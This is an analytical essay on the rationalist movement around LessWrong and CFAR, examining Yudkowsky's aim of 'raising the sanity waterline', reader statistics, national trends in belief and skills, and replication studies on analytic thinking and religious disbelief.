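# The rationalist movement and the "sanity waterline": what it aimed at, what it achieved and what else it caused

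## What the rationalists set out to do

The rationalist movement is a loose community of readers, bloggers and organisations that grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in early 2009. Its members start from the psychological finding that people make systematic errors of judgement, called cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to the first number they hear. They believe that people can learn to notice and correct for these errors. Apart from the name, they have little in common with rationalist philosophers such as Descartes and Leibniz, since most of them would rather check a belief against observation than derive it from first principles.

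Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, came to the subject from artificial intelligence. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson opened a group blog, Overcoming Bias. From August 2007 to April 2009 Yudkowsky posted nearly every day, first there and at the end on LessWrong. Readers call these posts the Sequences. There are some six hundred of them, on evidence, probability, self-deception and the nature of the mind, and they later became an edited book. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the topics on the old blog had drifted by 2009, and Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, where readers could also write posts. Readers' votes, called "karma", largely determined which posts were most prominent.

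The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in residential workshops, followed in 2012. It grew out of the Singularity Institute, whose staff wanted a separate body to develop exercises for local groups, schools and seminars while the institute focused on AI. *History of Less Wrong* dates the website's decline to around 2013, when many core members stopped posting because a physical community was growing in the San Francisco Bay Area, CFAR did most of its work offline, and the best-known writers left for their own blogs. Activity fell steadily through 2015 and 2016, until a team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017. After 2022, CFAR held no mainline workshop until November 2025.

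Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good, shares members and habits of thought with the rationalists. In *Rationality and Effective Altruism*, a talk to effective altruists in Melbourne, Whittlestone (2015) treated truth-seeking and the questioning of intuitions as central to effective altruism. The two movements are still distinct, because an effective altruist asks where a donation or a career does the most good, and can do that without having read Yudkowsky.

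### Two kinds of rationality

*The Cognitive Science of Rationality* gives the rationalists' usual division of rationality into epistemic and instrumental. Epistemic rationality means forming true beliefs, and one can measure it by comparing how a person revises beliefs with the rules of logic and probability. Someone who allows half an hour for a dental appointment, although the last four took an hour each, fails at this by ignoring the evidence. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals. Someone who wants to give a friend full attention over dinner, and knows that a phone on the table will prevent it, but puts the phone there anyway, fails at this despite having accurate beliefs.

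Yudkowsky thought the two belonged close together, and he judged reasoning by its results. His favourite illustration was Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an excellent record offers you two boxes, an open one containing a thousand dollars and a closed one. It has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Some philosophers argue that the rational choice is to take both, since the money is already in place. Yudkowsky replied that people who take one box leave richer, and that something is wrong with a theory of rational choice if its followers envy the choices other people make.

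True beliefs may not generally help a person win. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay, sets out the standard objection that knowing the facts helps people when they bear the consequences of their own mistakes, but on many public questions they benefit more from believing what is fashionable. This is a serious objection to any promise that clear thinking will make its students successful, but not to the more modest promise that they will be right more often.

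### The canary and the five-year survey

Yudkowsky set out the movement's best-known aim on 12 March 2009, in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*. The "sanity waterline" is his metaphor for the general level of reasoning in a society. As that level rises, fewer people hold beliefs that depend on poor reasoning.

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that a larger, less dramatic failure lies behind any dramatic one and makes it possible. As an atheist, he sees religion as the dramatic failure. He compares it to a dead canary in a coal mine, which is a sign of gas, and removing the bird does not remove the gas. If religion vanished overnight, he argues, the weaknesses of thought that allowed it to flourish would remain, so even a complete victory for campaigning atheists such as Richard Dawkins would leave the real work hardly begun.

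Yudkowsky then poses a thought experiment. What could a teacher teach, without mentioning religion or even hinting at it, that is true, useful as a general method, and would cause students to lose their religion? A survey five years later would compare the students with a control group. His proposed syllabus includes what counts as evidence and why, Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), and how to tell a real answer from a phrase that only stops further questions. He estimated that a quick introduction to nearly all of it would fill one undergraduate course with no prerequisites.

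He concludes from this that the waterline must now be very low, even at the top of science, because some Nobel laureates are religious. He names the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann. If all their colleagues had taken the course, he argues, those colleagues would either have corrected their beliefs or have pitied them too much to give them the prize.

The argument depends on the premise that faith is a symptom of bad reasoning, which a religious reader will reject. Readers who accept the premise still face a difficulty, because Aumann had clearly been introduced to probability. He is famous partly for a theorem about when rational people who update on evidence can agree to disagree. Yudkowsky's wording is consistent with this, since he says that the religious scientist is not *applying* a technical understanding of evidence. But then the scientist lacks a habit,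 and it is much less clear that one undergraduate course could teach it.

The thought experiment still has the unusual merit of being very nearly a controlled trial, with an intervention, a comparison group, a fixed follow-up and an outcome that the teacher may not coach. But he does not say how people would be assigned to the groups. If students chose the course themselves, those already drifting away from religion might be the ones to sign up, and the survey would find a difference that existed before the teaching began. Random assignment removes this selection effect. He came closer to it in the companion essay *A Sense That More Is Possible*, where he imagined sending half of the applicants through one version of a three-month summer programme and half through another, and surveying them all five years later. That design would show which version worked better, but it would need a third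 group, with no training, to show whether either worked at all.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment in the seventeen years since Yudkowsky proposed it. CFAR's early website promised long-term follow-ups with randomised admissions, but these concerned applicants to its own workshops and would have shown little about ordinary students in a classroom. The movement could not easily have used its own readers either. Yudkowsky described his crowd as the "nonconformist cluster" of atheists, libertarians, programmers and science-fiction fans, and such people have few religious beliefs to give up. The claim that teaching general reasoning shifts beliefs the teacher never mentions therefore remains a conjecture.

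### A craft, a community and a cause

Raising the waterline is an aim for society at large, distinct from two other aims set out in the same months. Later writers tend to conflate the three. *Why I'm Not A Postrat*, for instance, reduces the programme to raising the waterline and learning to win, and calls both unworkable.

One of the two aims was a craft of thinking that individuals could learn. In *A Sense That More Is Possible*, Yudkowsky asked why there are schools of martial arts but no schools of thinking. He answered partly that fighters can tell when a blow has landed, while people learning to reason get no such signal. He called the difficulty of telling successful training from failure the "blocking obstacle" to the whole project. He thought the usual psychology experiment, with an hour's practice against one bias and a test two weeks later, was far too small an effort. He described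 his own grasp of the art, outside one speciality, as only that of a street-fighter.

He returned to testing several times that spring, in the essays that LessWrong collects as *The Craft and the Community*. One draws on the philosopher Gillian Russell, who had written about martial-arts schools where students cannot try their skills for real and so defer to the master and to tradition. Another uses psychotherapy as a warning, because its schools multiplied while nobody measured which of them helped. A third sorts tests by purpose. A school can prove itself on a hard real-world problem, such as running a hedge fund, though the result will not show which part of its teaching was responsible. A researcher needs something that can be run on each of a hundred students, such as a good survey. An organisation that certifies people needs a test that stays reliable when they have a strong reason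 to cheat.

Yet one essay in the series makes the claim harder to test. Yudkowsky points out that probability theory and decision theory describe perfect reasoners, and that no theorem guarantees that a flawed reasoner will do better with each small step towards the ideal. People may get worse before they get better. This is a fair warning, but it lets a teacher excuse any disappointing result by saying that the students have not gone far enough. Only a long follow-up could distinguish a temporary decline from a course that does not work.

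Another objection to the craft concerns its promise of success in life. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* compares it with Olympic training. Better methods produce better athletes, but rivals copy them, and a performance that won in the 1950s would not earn a place on the team today. Where the prize goes to whoever is ahead of the others, a public method cannot be a lasting way to win. This is true of contests, but in much of life, such as keeping appointments or choosing a sensible medical treatment, a person can do better without anyone else losing.

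The remaining aim was a community that would develop the craft, which Yudkowsky thought his audience's temperament made harder. He complained that people in the nonconformist cluster eagerly voice disagreement but rarely voice agreement, and that they demand too many concessions before they will join anything. He somewhat envied churches, which give their members company and get a lot of work out of them, and wondered whether groups organised around good causes could do as well. In 2011, after visiting the New York chapter, he wrote its members a letter with a more cheerful version of the plan, in which they would invent and test methods "for making people awesome" and attract others by having fun.

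Yudkowsky described the series as a beginning. *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, which closes its argument, lists what was missing: ways to defeat akrasia (failing to do what one thinks best), ways to coordinate groups, and the training, teaching and verification needed for an experimental science. He had concentrated more on epistemic rationality than on instrumental rationality. He also warned readers not to get all their rationality from one author, because, as far as he knew, a body of knowledge that draws on a single person was the mark of a cult.

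A fourth motive, winning support for research on AI safety, lay beneath these aims from the start. In *Rationality*, an essay on what different causes gain from clear thinking, Yudkowsky wrote that his efforts to make the case for his institute had bogged down for years until he gave up and turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He explained his reasoning more fully in 2011. He said that research to make AI safe could not compete with sick kittens for donations unless the audience already understood ideas like scope insensitivity, the tendency to give about the same amount however many lives are at stake. So he went back and taught the basics, and he reported that the institute had grown faster since.

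Yudkowsky kept this motive out of LessWrong in its first weeks. *Topic That Must Not Be Named* records that he barred discussion of the singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, because the old blog had dwelt on them too much and on rationality too little. When the ban was about to expire, he confessed to "ulterior motives" in *The End of Sequences* and described the twenty-one months as a bet that readers would act. He invited them to support other causes if they preferred, including GiveWell, which recommends charities, and seasteading, the building of independent settlements at sea. But he admitted that he was betting on the share of their effort that would go to his own cause.

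This was no secret, and Yudkowsky argued that teaching reasoning honestly, without insisting on recruits, also served his cause best. But it makes success harder to judge. If a reader of the Sequences goes to work on AI risk, that achieves the fourth aim, but it is evidence of better reasoning only to someone who already agrees about AI risk.

### The intended audience

Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, denied that its mission was to bring rationality to the masses. She was replying to a commenter who had assumed this in an online discussion of why CFAR had not got further. From 2012 on, she wrote, CFAR had concentrated on fairly small sets of people who might strongly benefit the world, for example by contributing to AI safety.

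Other participants pointed out that CFAR had written on its early website of a community of "tens of thousands", and of equipping young rationalists to make better decisions for the future of society. A supporter had written in 2013 that its methods, if they worked and became public, could raise the waterline "on a global scale", and a donor to the 2015 fundraiser had used the same phrase as a cheer. Salamon then amended the denial, saying that when Yudkowsky first announced that the Singularity Institute wanted to spin off a rationality organisation, the group around him had thought of reaching millions of people, or at least hundreds of thousands, through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky had worked on a lesson about sunk costs (the error of carrying on because of what one has already spent) that someone who barely understood rationality could read aloud to a group. They had imagined winning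 over the sort of donor who gives to art museums. By the first short camps in 2012, they mostly planned to reach only people who would pay for a workshop and practise.

Salamon also conceded that CFAR's public statements had been deceptive "in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way", because its staff avoided contradicting anyone's hopes. One colleague rejected that description of his own work. Another colleague, who was there from 2017 to 2021, remembered repeated attempts to settle CFAR's aim and a number of staff who had been trying to raise the sanity waterline all along.

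Salamon's two statements are consistent because they concern different times. The first plans for the new organisation included reaching a broad public, but CFAR had mostly dropped that aim by the 2012 camps and did not make the change clear to its supporters. People gave money for the larger aim, so it is fair to ask what became of it, though it would be unfair to fault a workshop for eighty people because the nation reasons no better. CFAR's present ambitions are narrower still. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay*, its notice for autumn 2026, advertises something like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists".

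### First-order and second-order effects

In 2017 Scott Alexander, an early LessWrong contributor, described in Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* a widespread feeling that the community had made the least progress in the art of rationality. By then AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had become a scientific field, and effective altruism had become large and rich.

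Alexander distinguishes two kinds of effect. A first-order effect is a change in how well people reason, which is what the movement set out to produce. A second-order effect is any other consequence, such as a career, a company, a donation or a group that harms its members. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, a workshop might not change its students' judgement but still introduce two of them who go on to found a laboratory.

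Claims of either kind need an estimate of what would have happened without the movement. *The Craft & The Community*, a long post-mortem from 2017, mainly asks why the rationalists have not managed to "beat the control group", given that the median member seems about as successful as he or she would have been anyway. There was no control group, so that comparison rests on an impression. The essay also observes that the Sequences drew in people who prefer contemplation to action, many of them with depression or other troubles, so comparing members with the average person would be misleading too. Its chief example of somebody who did better by leaving is Patri Friedman, whose seasteading project signed an agreement with French Polynesia. The essay rightly cautions that this is only a correlation, since seasteading was already on Yudkowsky's list of worthy causes in April 2009, while Friedman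 was still around.

First-order effects can be measured, at least in principle, by teaching some applicants, turning others away at random and testing both groups. Second-order effects can't be tested this way because there was only one LessWrong, so any estimate of its influence on AI has to come from testimony, timing and the movement of people and money. Worry about AI is also older than the website. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machines in 1993, so some people would have taken the danger seriously even if Yudkowsky had never written a post. It is much harder to tell how many of them would have made it their life's work, and how soon.

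## Whether the writing changed how the public reasons

Writing was the movement's cheapest channel and the only one that could plausibly reach a whole society. For writing to raise the sanity waterline, people have to come across the texts, reading them has to improve how they think, and the improvement has to be large enough, or spread to enough other people, to move a national average. There is some evidence about the first step and very little about the other two.

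### The texts and their readers

The Sequences have always been free to read online, and in 2015 MIRI published more than three hundred of the essays as an e-book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Nobody has published a count of the people who finished them. The best early evidence comes from LessWrong's reader surveys. *2012 Survey Results* puts the number of people who did more than read at only about 600. Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, distrusted the figure because he knew people who arranged their lives around the community but had never heard of the survey. One used the chat channel more than the website, and another mostly went to meetups. Turnover was also high, so more people could have passed through than a steady membership would suggest.

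Yudkowsky's most popular work is probably *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he wrote as free fan fiction between 2010 and 2015. In it, an Oxford professor has raised Harry, who arrives at the school of magic intending to run experiments on it. The book is over 600,000 words long, and readers left more than 30,000 reviews on the site that hosted it. When Russian fans raised money in 2018 to print a translation, more than seven thousand people contributed.

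Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex ran from 2013 to 2020, and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, began in 2021. Together they have probably had the largest regular audience of anything the community has produced. His reader surveys have drawn around 8,000 responses in a good year, and the newsletter has more than 100,000 subscribers, most of whom don't pay.

Julia Galef, a co-founder of CFAR, wrote for people who had never heard of the rationalist movement. *The Scout Mindset* (2021) contrasts a soldier, who defends his existing beliefs, with a scout, who wants an accurate map. Galef argues that knowing about biases does little for people who don't want to see clearly. Her 2016 talk on the same theme has had several million views.

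These figures shouldn't be added up, because they count different things and many of the same people must appear in several of them. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred thousand people have read this material regularly at some time, and that millions have come across one of its ideas once. Both groups are also not typical of the public. A commenter in a 2016 LessWrong discussion thought the Harry Potter novel was a good attempt to interest people of above-average intelligence, and wished there were something similar for everyone else.

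### Words that travelled

Some of the community's vocabulary has reached people who have never visited its websites. To "steelman" an argument is to restate it in its strongest form before answering it, and journalists and podcast hosts now use the word without explaining it. In a "motte and bailey", someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the critic has gone. People also talk of "updating their priors", meaning revising a probability in light of evidence.

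The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte and bailey in a 2005 article, and Alexander brought it to a much larger audience in 2014. Priors come from Bayesian statistics, and the forecaster Nate Silver explained them to a very large readership in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). The public learned about cognitive bias far more from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which sold millions of copies, than from LessWrong. Most of these ideas would have reached educated readers without the movement, perhaps a little later and under other names.

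Alexander has attached probabilities to public predictions and scored them afterwards since 2014. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, publishes a similar list every year, and Kelsey Piper, one of its first writers, had belonged to the rationalist community before she joined. This is a traceable link between the blogs and a mainstream publication. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock had been scoring experts' forecasts since the 1980s, and his tournaments and his book *Superforecasting* (2015) gave editors an independent reason to try it.

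Using the movement's vocabulary is also weak evidence of good reasoning. A person can announce a steelman and then give a caricature of the opposing argument. The founding essay, *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, has long been cited within the movement. Well over a hundred pages link to it, but nearly all are posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum. The movement's warnings about AI have spread further than its vocabulary of reasoning, but people can agree with a warning without reasoning any better.

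### What a measure of the waterline would need

LessWrong reposted the founding essay in 2013, and commenters on *[SEQ RERUN] Raising the Sanity Waterline* saw little progress after four years. One asked for evidence that the waterline had moved at all. *Measuring the Sanity Waterline*, posted in December 2016, starts from the management maxim that what gets measured gets managed, and asks readers to spend five minutes thinking of ways to measure a civilisation's sanity.

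The author's own list drew largely on statistics that the United Nations already collects. It counted school and university enrolment and awareness of world events in a society's favour, and religiosity, births to adolescents and spending on unproven medical treatments against it. The author admitted that these are indirect measures, since many things besides clear thinking affect them.

Commenters objected to nearly every item. One noticed that people who believe the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 often do better than average on quizzes about world events. They know a lot but go wrong because they never check individual claims. Another asked whether a country that sends 98% of its young people to college is saner than one that sends 30% and trains the rest on the job. A third pointed out that "proven to work" is a poor test of a medical treatment, because a proven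 benefit may be tiny. Religion may also give its followers company and a sense of purpose, so people who give it up could be worse off even if their beliefs become truer.

Someone then raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A government could, for example, raise enrolment by handing out worthless degrees. The author replied that twenty such measures would be hard to fake at once, and asked readers to imagine a dystopia that did well on all of them without being much saner. This answers the worry about deliberate gaming reasonably well, but it doesn't help with the earlier problem, because twenty measures that all depend mainly on national wealth will rise and fall together however well people reason.

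More promising suggestions involved asking people questions directly. One commenter proposed the Brier score, which rewards accurate probabilities. If a person gives an event probability *p*, the score is (*p* − 1)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, averaged over many predictions. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% always scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*, so people can expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe.

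The second term in that formula would make a national series hard to interpret, because it depends on how uncertain the events are and no forecaster can reduce it. Forecasting questions also expire, so each round of the survey would need new ones. If the average score improved between 2016 and 2026, the public might be reasoning better, or the organisers might have picked events that were easier to predict.

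Another commenter took the metaphor more literally and proposed ranking questions by difficulty, using the survey data to set the exact order. Rejecting astrology would come near the bottom, basic science in the middle, resistance to cognitive biases above that, and the "correct contrarian" positions at the top. The commenter's examples of these positions were cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, molecular nanotechnology and existential risks.

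Psychologists call a test like this a Guttman scale. Anyone who gets a hard item right on such a scale should get all the easier ones right too. Checking this would show whether "waterline" is a good metaphor, since water covers everything below a given height. Real people seem unlikely to fit the pattern. A devout Nobel laureate in chemistry passes difficult items and fails what Yudkowsky regards as an easy one, and someone may reject astrology merely because their friends laugh at it. Defenders of the metaphor can say that it ranks skills, and that a person who reliably applies a skill will avoid the mistakes it prevents. But people apply skills unevenly, and least on the subjects they care about most. The proposed scale has a worse defect at the top, where the highest marks go to people who agree with LessWrong.

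A usable measure would therefore test reasoning separately from opinions, using questions of known and constant difficulty, and would be repeated for years on a random sample of the population. Judging the movement's effect would also require a record of what each person had read. Nobody built such a measure. The post received nine points in LessWrong's voting, compared with 178 for Yudkowsky's essay on schools of thinking.

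### Which way the national trends point

Existing surveys cover some of the same topics, but none began in 2009, so comparisons have to start from the survey round closest to that year. The longest-running series are American.

Religion, which Yudkowsky treated as a sign of how well the public reasons, has changed the most. In the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study, which surveyed about 35,000 American adults in each round, the share with no religious affiliation rose from 16% in 2007 to 23% in 2014 and 29% in 2023–24, while the Christian share fell from 78% to 62%. On Yudkowsky's premise, this counts as a rising waterline. But in the General Social Survey, which has covered religion since 1972, the unaffiliated share began rising in the early 1990s, when Yudkowsky was a child. Pew's yearly figures have also been roughly level since about 2020.

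Belief in the paranormal has barely changed. Gallup found in 2025 that 39% of Americans believed in ghosts, compared with 38% in 2001 and 32% in 2005. About a quarter believed in astrology, much the same as twenty years earlier.

The fullest study of belief in conspiracy theories was published in 2022 by the political scientist Joseph Uscinski and colleagues. They compared the share of Americans who believed 46 theories at different times, in some cases half a century apart, and did the same for six theories in six European countries. They also tracked Americans' general tendency to see conspiracies from 2012 to 2021. Contrary to a widespread impression, they found no systematic increase, but they found no sign of improvement either.

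Adult skills have stagnated or declined, according to the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tested literacy and numeracy in most member countries in 2011–12 and again in 2022–23. Of the countries that took part both times, only Denmark and Finland clearly improved in literacy, though numeracy rose in several more. American adults averaged 258 in literacy in 2023, about twelve points lower than in 2017. The survey comes closer to measuring reasoning than a question about ghosts does, because its harder items require people to compare sources and draw inferences. The 2022–23 round added a test of adaptive problem solving, which comes closer still but has no earlier results for comparison.

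If the waterline is the average of these measures, it hasn't obviously risen. Religion declined, which Yudkowsky would count as an improvement, but adults got worse at understanding written text. This counts somewhat against the idea that religion is a gauge of general reasoning.

### Why the movement would not show up in them

Even perfect national surveys could not detect an effect of the size one might reasonably expect. The arithmetic below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, not estimates.

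Suppose a million people read the Sequences or something like them, and that each improves by 0.2 standard deviations on a good test of reasoning. That would move an average reader from the 50th to about the 58th percentile, a respectable result for a book. Suppose further that the adult population is 250 million and nobody else changes. The national average rises by

1,000,000 × 0.2 ÷ 250,000,000 = 0.0008 standard deviations.

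If two surveys, one before and one after, each sampled 10,000 people at random, their averages would differ by chance alone. The standard error of that difference is √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000), or about 0.014 standard deviations. A real shift must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.04, for the surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The illustrative effect is one-fiftieth of that, and detecting it would take about 24 million interviews in each survey.

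Fifty million people would have to read the texts, and each improve by 0.2 standard deviations, before the surveys could reliably detect the effect. Average American literacy has also fallen by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation since 2017, about 250 times the illustrative gain. No statistical adjustment for age, schooling or immigration would be exact enough to isolate a gain that small.

A defender could object that this ignores indirect influence. Readers of Slate Star Codex include journalists, officials and teachers, and one persuaded editor may affect many people who have never heard of the blog. *Measuring the Sanity Waterline* attributed a version of this idea to CFAR, called it "trickle down rationality", and doubted it would work. (A commenter replied that CFAR's theory instead rested on researching new habits of thought.) Such influence is still possible, but for the surveys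 to detect it, each reader would have to pass the full benefit on to about fifty others, and it is hard to get the full benefit even by reading the texts oneself.

Reaching everyone would make a visible difference. *Measuring the Sanity Waterline* also describes a society in which every child spends at least a semester on "A Human's Guide to Words", the part of the Sequences about confusions caused by language. If that raised each pupil's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for the whole age group would rise by the same amount, five times the smallest change that two ordinary surveys could detect. Yudkowsky's undergraduate course would have had the same advantage if universities had required it. A website that people find for themselves mostly reaches those who already like arguing about probability.

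National trends can rule out a very large effect, such as a general transformation of public reasoning, but they can't distinguish a modest success from complete failure. The fall in literacy doesn't count against the movement, since scores might have fallen just as far without it. A randomized trial would provide more useful evidence. It could assign people to read either the Sequences or another long book, then test both groups. About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations. If only half of them did the reading, the average gain would halve and each group would need about 1,600. The movement has raised money for much larger projects and could afford such a trial, but none seems to exist.

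### Whether better reasoning weakens religious belief

Yudkowsky's five-year survey depends on the claim that better reasoning weakens faith, a claim psychologists have studied directly. In 2012 Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan published five studies in *Science* under the title "Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief."

The first study used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did better on the test believed slightly less in God.

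The other four studies were experiments intended to show that analytic thinking reduces religious belief. In one, 57 students looked at photographs of either Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. Those who saw the discus thrower averaged 61.6 and those who saw *The Thinker* averaged 41.4, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. In two others, people unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words such as "analyze" and "ponder". In the last, people answered questions about their faith that were printed in a font that was either easy or hard to read.

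A gap of twenty points from looking at a statue was suspiciously large. Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, repeated the sculpture experiment with 941 people at a community college, a Catholic university, a Lutheran university and an online labour market. They published their plan beforehand and had Gervais check the materials. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations in the opposite direction to the original result, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.25. At the Lutheran university, students who had seen *The Thinker* believed in God rather more than the others.

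The replication team also gave the same people a task with a known result, to show that it could detect a real effect. Participants imagined entering a casino and seeing a gambler throw three dice. Those told that all three came up six guessed that he had been throwing for longer than did those told that two came up six and one came up three, although the result of a throw doesn't depend on how many came before it. The team found this bias at about its expected size, 0.35 standard deviations.

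The original experiments also have a more basic problem. Sanchez and colleagues point out that later work with large samples suggests the prompts did not make people more analytic. If so, the experiments could not show what more analytic thinking does. Neither *The Thinker* nor the word puzzles improved scores on the reflection test, and a study with more than 7,000 people found no benefit from awkward fonts. In *Analytic atheism revisited*, Gervais and Norenzayan (2018) said they were no longer confident in the sculpture result after another failed replication, and called the replication record of similar experiments "shaky at best". FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief*, lists three attempts to replicate the 2012 paper, of which two failed and one had mixed results.

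The correlation in the first study has held up. Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, found it when they combined 31 studies with 15,078 participants. Some researchers suspected that taking the test first made people temporarily less devout, so they also ran four new studies that measured belief in a separate session, and the correlation remained. Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries*, gave firmer evidence against this suspicion with 7,771 students. Average belief was 50.4 out of 100 among those who took the test first and 51.6 among those who took it second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

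The correlation is small, though. Ghasemi and colleagues put it at −0.13 and the earlier meta-analysis found −0.18, so differences in reflection account for roughly two or three per cent of the variation in belief. Each extra correct answer on the three-question test went with belief about four points lower on the 100-point scale. Because the test is so short, it probably understates the relation. An earlier study of 13 countries found no relation in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic or New Zealand, where religion is weak, and a study of 16 countries found none in Nigeria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia, where it is strong.

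Byrd, Stich and Sytsma (2025), in *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures*, come closest to Yudkowsky's question, because they asked whether people had left the religion of their childhood. People who did better on reflection tests were more likely to have left. The effect was again small, and a correlation between a current test score and a decision made years ago can't show that reflection caused the decision.

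One theory holds that reflection checks intuitions, including religious ones, so it should lower religious belief generally. A rival theory holds that people use reflection to defend their own group's views, so clever believers should believe more firmly than others. Because earlier samples were lopsided, *Cognitive Reflection and Religious Belief* (Şeker and Yilmaz, 2025) recruited large and comparable numbers of religious and non-religious people. Its results favour the first theory, which supports Yudkowsky's premise. But *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers* reports two large preregistered experiments that point the other way. Perhaps people who are made to reflect become less sure of whatever they think, including atheism.

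Sanchez and colleagues generously assume that the whole correlation is causal, so that a gain of one standard deviation in analytic thinking lowers belief by 0.18 standard deviations. A course that improved reasoning by 0.2 standard deviations would then lower belief by 0.036, or between one and two points out of 100. To detect this in the five-year survey, Yudkowsky would need about 12,000 students in each group. He would need nearly 500 even if his course raised reasoning by a full standard deviation, which would be extraordinary for one semester.

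None of this refutes him, because nobody has tested anything like the course he described. Looking at a statue for two minutes doesn't teach people what evidence is, and the reflection test mostly measures whether people stop to check an answer. His syllabus includes the claim that minds are made entirely of non-mental parts, which conflicts with most religions whether or not a teacher mentions them. Students might lose their faith over that claim without getting much better at trick questions. In that case, the survey would measure whether they had accepted a philosophical position and would no longer be useful as a gauge of general reasoning.

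The clearest evidence that training affects beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Reflection Predicts and Leads To Decreased Conspiracy Belief* reports a negative correlation between reflection and belief in conspiracy theories across 48 cultures, and an experiment in which training people against common biases lowered such belief. Conspiracy theories are also a better indicator than religion of how well people reason. They are bad explanations of public events, the kind of error Yudkowsky's lessons on evidence address, and far fewer sane people have upbringings or friendships that depend on them.

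### Changing one dogma for another

Another reason to doubt religion as a gauge is that someone who gives it up may adopt beliefs that are no better supported. A commenter on *Measuring the Sanity Waterline* asked what would happen to the waterline if all the Seventh-day Adventists in America became atheists and joined militant anti-fascist groups. Outsiders will find the Adventists' doctrines about the Sabbath and the end of the world baseless, but Adventists also live long and healthy lives. The commenter thought the converts would have exchanged those doctrines for beliefs that were just as dogmatic and more likely to get somebody hurt.

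The post's author largely accepted the point, and said that religion was only one of a larger class of mistakes, all of which should go underwater as a society becomes saner. Yudkowsky had allowed for this from the start, but it means that a fall in religion is good news only if the other mistakes decline too. Pew's surveys of people without a religion give reason for caution. A report from early 2024 found that about seven in ten of them believe in God or another higher power, mostly not the God of the Bible. In the 2023–24 Landscape Study, nearly two-thirds described themselves as "nothing in particular" rather than atheist or agnostic. These people have left an institution, but few seem to have done so by applying Occam's razor.

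The same commenter doubted that religion is a coherent category and asked, at least partly in earnest, why Confucianism should count as a religion when communism and LessWrong itself do not. A better outcome measure would cover many kinds of beliefs that have little evidence behind them, including secular and political ones, and would need judges from outside the movement to choose them.

### The replication crisis

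Gervais and Norenzayan's problem was a common one. In the early 2010s psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale, and many did not produce the original results. The largest early effort, published in 2015, repeated 100 studies and got a statistically significant result in the original direction for a little over a third of them. This mattered more to the rationalists than to most readers, because Yudkowsky had presented the Sequences as lessons from experimental psychology and had finished them just before these failures began to emerge.

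Priming research held up worst, but the term covers two different effects. The older one, in which seeing a word speeds up recognition of a related word, is well established. People who have just read "water", for example, identify "drink" more quickly. In the looser sense, priming means that trivial cues change how people behave, and most findings of this kind have not held up. The most famous came from a 1996 experiment in which students who had handled words associated with old age walked away more slowly. Other researchers failed to reproduce it in 2012.

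Yudkowsky's essay *Priming and Contamination* stands up better than its title might suggest. It does not mention the walking experiment. It describes the recognition of related words, the task of naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and an experiment on anchoring. In that experiment, people considered whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below a given figure. They then recognised words about heat more quickly if the figure was high, and words about cold more quickly if it was low. These are among the more dependable findings in priming research. The essay also relies on a study of shop signs such as "Limit 12 per customer", whose lead author was Brian Wansink. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. This is a reason to distrust the sign study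 but does not refute it.

The essay is most mistaken at its end, where it goes beyond the experiments and warns that a single quick image can be enough to set off confirmation bias, so that "the bottom line is already decided". People recognise a word faster by only milliseconds, and nothing in the cited work shows that this decides what they conclude. Alexander went further in a 2009 LessWrong series that opened with *Never Leave Your Room*, claiming that chance stimuli could take over a reader's judgement for minutes at a time. LessWrong's page on priming still lists the series but notes that the replication crisis hit this literature heavily, and its page on the replication crisis acknowledges that early posts cited results that failed to replicate.

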